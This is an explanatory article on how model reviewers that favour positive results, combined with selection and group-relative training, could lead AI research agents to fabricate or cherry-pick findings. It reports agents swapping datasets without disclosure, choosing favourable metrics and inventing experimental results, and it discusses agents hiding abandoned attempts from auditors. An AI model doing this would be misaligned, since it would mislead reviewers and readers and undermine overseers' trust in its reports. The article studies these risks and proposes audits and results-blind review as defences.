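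The AI Scientist-v2 reported both measures in 40% to 70% of runs, depending on the condition, and often replaced them with others such as training loss. It reported just one of the two measures in only two runs, and chose the less favourable one both times. These agents therefore showed a much clearer preference for good outcomes when they compared finished attempts than when they chose how to measure success.

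### What a reviewer can't see in the paper

In another test, Luo and colleagues gave the agents data in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were wrong, which limits a legitimate method to an accuracy of about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 reported an accuracy above 97% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or a dataset of its own, rather than training on the test data, and some of its papers didn't mention the replacement. A reviewer who had only such a paper would see an excellent result.

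Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect such faults. For each of four problems, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine 200 research projects, half of which had the problem. The auditor received either the paper alone or the paper with the agent's logs and code. The table gives the percentage of projects it classified correctly; guessing would score about 50%.

| Problem | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
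|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Logs and code helped the auditor with every type of problem. For selection by test results, it caught 67% of real cases, up from 32%, with almost no change in false alarms. This makes sense because the logs include abandoned attempts, which the paper usually omits.

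The comparison may understate how much a reviewer can learn from the paper alone. Neither agent had trained on test data, so Luo and colleagues created examples of that fault by editing the code and logs. If they left the paper unchanged, no one could have found the fault by reading it. The auditor also knew which problem to look for, which made its task easier than an ordinary review.

Even with logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a given problem, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. That could be accurate enough for choosing papers to examine more closely, but not for penalizing papers automatically.

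*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) also notes that a model reviewer that reads only the manuscript can't tell whether an agent ran the experiments it describes, so it recommends reviewers that can examine code and data. An agent can hide a null result by inventing a positive one. A reward based only on the paper may be higher for the invented result, even if the reviewer would have scored an honest null result fairly.

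*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a test for research agents in simulated laboratories, uses a judge that reads the log as well as the report. The judge marks separate items for whether the report gives the correct answer and whether the agent obtained the evidence for it during that run. A run that fails a core item scores zero. Under such a scheme, an agent should score well for reporting no effect when there is none and badly for claiming one. However, the scheme requires someone to know the correct answer in advance, which is rarely possible in real research.

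### Human reviewers on agents' papers

Gaddipati and colleagues compared how language models and humans reviewed papers written by six research agents. They described the hypotheses, experiments and findings of eight award-winning papers from the 2025 ICML conference, then used these descriptions to prepare the agents' inputs. The agents produced 45 papers, eight of which were too short to review. An automated conference system with three model reviewers accepted 10 of the other 37.

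Experienced machine-learning researchers then reviewed those 10 papers, with three reviews planned for each. They were much harsher, and each agent's average rating fell between borderline reject and reject. In 59% of their reviews, they reported fabricated or unsupported claims. Some papers still had placeholders instead of dataset and metric names.

Two features of the study's design widened the gap between the model and human reviewers. Gaddipati and colleagues told the human reviewers that AI systems had written the papers, to discourage charitable readings. They also gave them only the papers that the models had accepted, so regression to the mean would make the human scores lower even if both sets of reviewers were equally strict. Because people didn't review the 27 papers that the models rejected, it's unknown whether they would have accepted any of them. The models' acceptance rate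 of 27% is not especially lenient for a machine-learning conference, although it may be lenient for these papers.

Across the 10 papers, the correlation between model and human scores was 0.29 for the overall rating, 0.77 for soundness and 0.84 for contribution. Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that model reviewers capture some aspects of quality but combine them badly. With so few papers, the 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from about −0.42 to 0.78, so the true overall correlation may be no lower than the other two.

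The results for CycleResearcher suggest that people also have trouble spotting invented findings. It ran no experiments, so any new experimental results in its papers were fictional. Yet the human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate of any agent they assessed. Two of its papers received a borderline accept from one reviewer. Replacing a model reviewer with a human who also saw only the paper therefore wouldn't remove the incentive to invent good results.

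None of this shows a preference for positive results. Gaddipati and colleagues didn't compare papers by outcome, and the human reviewers complained mainly about fabrication, missing details and weak experiments.

### When an agent finds a null result

The clearest example of a null result from a research agent comes from The AI Scientist-v2. The agent proposed penalizing large changes in a neural network's internal state from one step to the next, and predicted that this would help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts. It reported that in its experiments on arithmetic expressions, the penalty did not significantly improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

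Yamada and colleagues submitted the paper to a workshop at ICLR 2025 with the organisers' consent. Human reviewers, who knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. These scores were above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew the paper as planned. Reviewers appreciated the negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked.

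The setting was unusually favorable to a null result. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", specifically asked for negative findings and accepted 70% of submissions. The agent's writing instructions also described negative and inconclusive results as valid contributions. The case shows that an agent can write up a null result that human reviewers find worthwhile, at least when it is instructed that such results are welcome. It doesn't show how the same paper would have fared with a model reviewer using an ordinary conference form, which researchers could examine with an outcome-swap test.

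Another run shows how a null result can start to look like a success inside the system. The AI Scientist-v2 tested a way to stop image classifiers from relying on misleading cues such as colour. On two of the three datasets in the main experiments, every method scored 100%. On the third, the main measure was accuracy on the group of images the classifier handled worst. Ordinary training scored 80.9%, and three variants of the new method scored 81.5%, 79.8% and 71.1%.

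A model that examined the figures wrote in one comment, correctly, that there was little or no improvement. But its summary said that the variant that had scored 71.1% made the classifier more robust. That variant also had the largest gap between overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy. It did best on only one measure, how much its predictions changed when the images changed.

The model may simply have misread a chart, and one run can't show how often this happens or whether such errors usually favour success. But the system feeds comments on figures into later prompts, so a mistake like this could influence which experiments it tries next.

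One case in Gaddipati and colleagues' study may point weakly in the other direction. The language-model reviewers accepted a paper by Tiny Scientist, one of the six agents, that a human reviewer criticized for "complete model failure". Either the paper reported the failure openly and they didn't consider it disqualifying, or it presented the failure as a success and they missed it. The human reviewer's published comment is too short to tell which.

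## How selection and training enlarge a small preference

A preference of half a point would matter little if an editor read every paper and reached their own decision. It matters more when software uses the score to pick one paper out of hundreds, or to train the model that writes them. Nobody appears to have measured the preference in current model reviewers, so the calculations here assume its size. They treat a paper's score as

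s = q + bz + e,

where q is the paper's merit, z is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a null one, b is the bonus for a positive result, and e is chance error. In most of the examples, b is 0.5 points on a ten-point scale and the errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model also assumes that every positive paper gets the same bonus.

### Picking the best paper

Suppose two papers have equal merit and only one has a positive result. The positive paper scores 0.5 points higher on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The positive paper therefore gets the higher score with probability Φ(0.5/0.71) ≈ 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

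Averaging five reviews of each paper would cut the standard deviation of the errors to 0.22, and the positive paper would win 94% of the time. Averaging helps identify the better paper when merit differs, but it also reduces the random error that sometimes lets an equally good null paper win.

Stricter selection has a similar effect. The table shows what share of the selected papers would be positive, given a large pool of equally good papers, half of them positive.

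| Papers selected | Bonus of 0.25 | Bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 60% | 69% |
| Top 10% | 71% | 87% |
| Top 1% | 80% | 95% |

Uniform leniency still makes no difference to the ranking, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out.

### Searching for a positive result

An agent can also change how many of its papers have positive results. Suppose that, as in Pollanen's example, 10% of the hypotheses it tests are true and the significance level is 0.05, but that each analysis has a power of 0.8. If the agent tests 1,000 hypotheses and analyzes each one once, it gets 80 true positives and 45 false positives, so 36% of its significant results are false.

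If the agent runs five independent analyses per study and reports the best, the chance of at least one significant result rises to almost 100% (1 − 0.2⁵) for a true hypothesis and 22.6% (1 − 0.95⁵) for a false one. It then reports about 304 significant results, 204 of them false. The table compares this strategy with others. Every row except the second assumes one analysis per study.

| Strategy | Papers with a significant result | Share of these that are false | Average bonus per paper |
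|---|---|---|---|
| Report every study | 12.5% | 36% | 0.06 |
| Report the best of five analyses | 30% | 67% | 0.15 |
| Test hypotheses with a 50% chance of being true | 42.5% | 6% | 0.21 |
| Test hypotheses with a 90% chance of being true | 72.5% | 0.7% | 0.36 |
| Write up only significant results | 100% | 36% | 0.50 |

The second row is close to the worst case, because five analyses of the same data usually give similar results and so add less chance of a false positive than five independent analyses would.

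Choosing easier questions earns the agent a larger bonus than repeated analysis and produces few false findings, but the papers mostly confirm what people already expected. Dropping null studies earns it the most per paper, although it must run eight studies for each paper it writes. Each paper is as reliable as an ordinary significant result, but readers never learn about the other seven studies.

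### Training within a group

Training can turn a bonus into a habit. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to improve a model's mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a reward r_i. The *group-relative advantage* of answer *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

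Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every reward rises by two points, the mean also rises by two, so the advantages stay the same. The next table applies the formula to four equally good papers, two with positive results, and leaves out chance errors.

| Reviewer | Positive papers | Null papers | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
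| Neutral | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0 for all four |
| Two points too lenient | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 0 for all four |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 6.5, 6.5 | 6, 6 | +1 for positive, −1 for null |
| Bonus of 0.05 | 6.05, 6.05 | 6, 6 | +1 for positive, −1 for null |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the tiny bonus count as much as the larger one. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *PearlVLA* (2026), a robotics paper, uses 10⁻⁶, which is far too small to change the result here.

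Exact ties are rare, however, when the reviewer's scores vary by chance. In a large group that is half positive and half null, the average advantage of positive papers exceeds that of null papers by about

b / √(v + b²/4),

where v is the variance due to chance errors and differences in merit. With equal merit and the usual errors, the gap is 0.89 for a bonus of 0.5 and 0.10 for a bonus of 0.05, compared with 2 when the papers otherwise tie. A tiny bonus therefore has a tiny effect in most groups, though it always pushes in the same direction.

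*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that if a grader wrongly fails 5% of correct answers at random, 34% of groups of eight correct answers will contain a spurious difference in grades. If one of the eight fails, it gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35. But random errors don't consistently favor one kind of answer, so much of their effect cancels out over many groups.

Developers can leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the division gives too much weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers get the same reward. Without it, the four papers would have advantages of ±0.25 for the larger bonus and ±0.025 for the smaller one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that another variant, DAPO, skips groups in which all the rewards are the same. DAPO would skip the four papers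 if the reviewer were neutral, but not if it gave a bonus.

The choice makes a practical difference when rewards are noisy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a Llama model with scores from a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The change had little effect in mathematics, where every answer was either right or wrong. Review scores are probably more like the reward model's scores.

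Amplification can also be harmless. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, an item named by one of 40 people could get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. Training diverged for one model, but another trained successfully with a length control. The paper describes the problem as a worst case.

The prompt determines what an agent can learn from these advantages. If the prompt fixes the question, all the papers in a group share it, so training can't reward choosing an easier one. Training can still reward extra analyses, bolder wording, selective reporting or invented numbers if these raise the score, but the agent can't learn to repeat a positive result that came purely from luck. If the prompt is more open, for example allowing any question about reading instruction, the agent can also learn to choose questions with predictable answers.

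### Reward over-optimisation

*Reward over-optimisation* occurs when a model's score keeps rising while the quality that the score should measure stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between score and quality grows as optimisation gets stronger. The standard early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and provided the preferences used to train smaller proxy models.

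Gold scores rose roughly with √K at first, then levelled off or fell. K is the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. *DeepSeekMath* adds a penalty for this divergence to its training objective. For selection, Wahi cites an upper limit of log n − (n − 1)/n on the divergence from choosing the best of n outputs, which is about 3.2 when n is 64.

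Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

v_q √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where v_q is the standard deviation of true quality, M is the number of comparisons between answers in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. K should therefore be about log(pM). If p is 1% and M is 300,000, that is 8.0. Ten times as much data would raise it to 10.3 and the achievable gain by only about 13%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

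More data helps in this model because the comparisons depend only on true quality and random noise. That assumption fails if human referees consistently favour positive results. A model reviewer trained on more of their scores would then learn more accurately how much to raise the score of a positive result. For example, in *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) partly reward a model reviewer for matching each paper's average human rating, so its reward would be lower if it left out a bonus that the referees had given. They developed the reviewer to write better reviews, not to reward research agents.

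If the reviewer judged merit perfectly apart from the bonus, the top-scoring paper could be at most 0.5 points worse than the best one available, because a larger difference in merit would outweigh the bonus. The loss can be much greater when the reviewer also misses serious faults, because an invented positive result then gets full marks for merit as well as the bonus.

Accepting bad work may harm training more than rejecting good work. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), false negatives in a reward tend to delay learning, while exploitable false positives can make it stall or collapse. By that logic, a reviewer that accepts fabricated successes would do more harm than one that undervalues some honest null results.

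*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a clear case of over-optimisation in legal reasoning. During GRPO training, the proxy reward rose, but accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model's answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. Wahi describes a milder case from a production system, in which a revised prompt used a model judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for matching the system's explanations to the judge's rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

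### What researchers have observed in agents

Research agents have shown some of the behaviours that a bonus for positive results would reward. In their inversion test, Luo and colleagues found that agents preferred high test scores, which is close to reporting the best of five analyses. One of their agents may also have looked for easy datasets. Agents probably leave some failures out of their papers, but nobody has measured how many of these would count as null results.

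Bolder wording can raise scores too, but Li, Wang and colleagues found that the gains from repeated rewriting shrank after the second pass. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to keep raising scores indefinitely.

These findings don't show that review scores taught agents the behaviours, because the experiments didn't compare agents before and after training on such scores. CycleResearcher's training used such scores, so it would be a better test case. Researchers could compare how often it reports positive results before and after that training, using the same research questions.

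### Dilution and auditing

Real differences in merit between papers reduce the effect of a small bonus. Suppose merit varies with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, roughly the spread of average human scores in Fichtl and colleagues' sample. A positive paper then beats a randomly chosen null paper about 60% of the time, down from 76%. Chance errors matter more in close cases. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that they can reverse the sign of an advantage when they are about as large as the true gap in quality.

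Dilution slows the effect of a bonus, but repeated selection can still make it large. Suppose a developer keeps a pool of research strategies. Half of them reliably produce positive results, and the two halves have the same average merit. In each round, the strategies compete in random pairs, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. If the strategies that produce positive results win 60% of their pairings with the others, their share of the pool rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 74% after five and 89% after ten.

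Another objection is that a reviewer with access to code and logs could remove the incentive to search for positive results. Luo and colleagues' audit gives a rough estimate of how much this access helps. Selecting results by test score raised the chance of a flag from about 27% to 67% when the auditor had logs and code, but only from about 25% to 32% when it had the paper alone.

Running five analyses instead of one raises the average bonus by 0.09 points. If reviewers saw the logs and code, it would also raise the chance of a flag by 40 percentage points, so deducting 0.22 points from each flagged paper would cancel the gain. If they saw only the paper, the deduction would have to be about 1.3 points. Honest papers would lose an average of 0.06 points under the smaller deduction and 0.32 under the larger one.

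This estimate assumes that the agent doesn't adapt. If the audit becomes part of the reward, an agent can learn to hide abandoned attempts as well as avoid them, so the logs should come from software the agent can't edit. The auditor also has to look for omissions. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must examine 150 experiment logs and decide whether the authors left out unfavourable comparisons. The paper warns that agents often accept reported results at face value.

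Fixing the analysis in advance would leave less to audit. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that authors register their plans and that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tested. For studies that use a language model to produce or label data, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests committing to a procedure and running the final analysis on the next eligible model released. This is only a partial safeguard, since at least one configuration for manipulating the result still worked on four of the six models released after the paper's own commitment.

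### Rewarding the question and the method

Results-blind review addresses the problem more directly. The reviewer scores only the question and method, either before the agent collects any data or from a finished paper with the results removed. Since the two versions of the reading trial have the same question and method, they would get the same score apart from random variation. The agent would gain nothing under this reward by running extra analyses, inventing a result or overstating a weak one.

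Scoring the plan before the experiment runs is safer than removing the results from a finished paper, because an agent that has seen its results can rewrite the hypothesis and method to fit them. The title, discussion and follow-up experiments can also reveal whether the method worked.

Neither approach stops a reviewer from guessing the result. Suppose the reviewer gives each plan 0.5 points multiplied by the probability of a significant finding. Plans testing hypotheses with a 90% chance of being true would then get 0.36 points on average, and those testing hypotheses with a 10% chance would get 0.06, the same as if the reviewer saw the results. Results-blind review would remove the incentive to run more analyses but leave the full incentive to choose easier questions. The review form could reduce that remaining incentive by including separate questions about how useful the study would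 be if it found an effect and if it found none.

The reward is also the same for an agent that carries out a good plan carefully and one that writes the plan and makes up the data. It gives no credit for a surprising discovery or a sensible change of method when the first one fails. A developer could therefore add a second score for whether the agent followed the plan, reported every planned analysis and drew conclusions that the data support.

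Under group-relative training, giving the plan a larger weight in this combination doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the second score has a weight of 30% and still contains a bonus of 0.5 points, which adds 0.15 to the total. If four papers follow the same plan, their plan scores are equal and cancel out. If the papers also tie on everything except the bonus, dividing by the standard deviation restores the advantages of +1 and −1. The developer would need to remove the bonus from the second score, leave out the division, or compare papers that follow different plans.

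A limited search found no trial of results-blind review with model reviewers. The closest evidence is Al-Amodi's experiment with GPT-4o-mini, in which removing numerical detail from abstracts lowered their scores by an average of 1.97 points out of 100, and adding it to other abstracts raised theirs by 1.64. The edits also changed figures such as dataset sizes, and they left the papers' conclusions in place, so the model could still see whether a method had worked. The experiment does suggest that removing a paper's results could lower its score by an amount that depends on how many numbers the paper contains.

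Human referees have tried reviewing papers without seeing the results. In Mahoney's experiment, referees who saw no results recommended the paper about as strongly as those who saw results that confirmed their beliefs. The Scientist reported that the journal *BMC Psychology* later planned to test results-free review on ten manuscripts, then randomly assign others to results-free or ordinary review. In results-free review, the journal would accept manuscripts in principle based only on their rationale and methods.

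A trial with research agents would need to measure their behaviour as well as their scores. Developers could train copies of one agent with ordinary review scores, results-blind scores, or results-blind scores plus an audit, then give every copy hypotheses that the experimenters know to be true or false. They could count the analyses each copy runs, the null results it reports and the false findings it claims. The agents should be free to choose between easy and difficult questions, because otherwise results-blind scoring might look successful even if it left agents with an incentive to choose easy ones.
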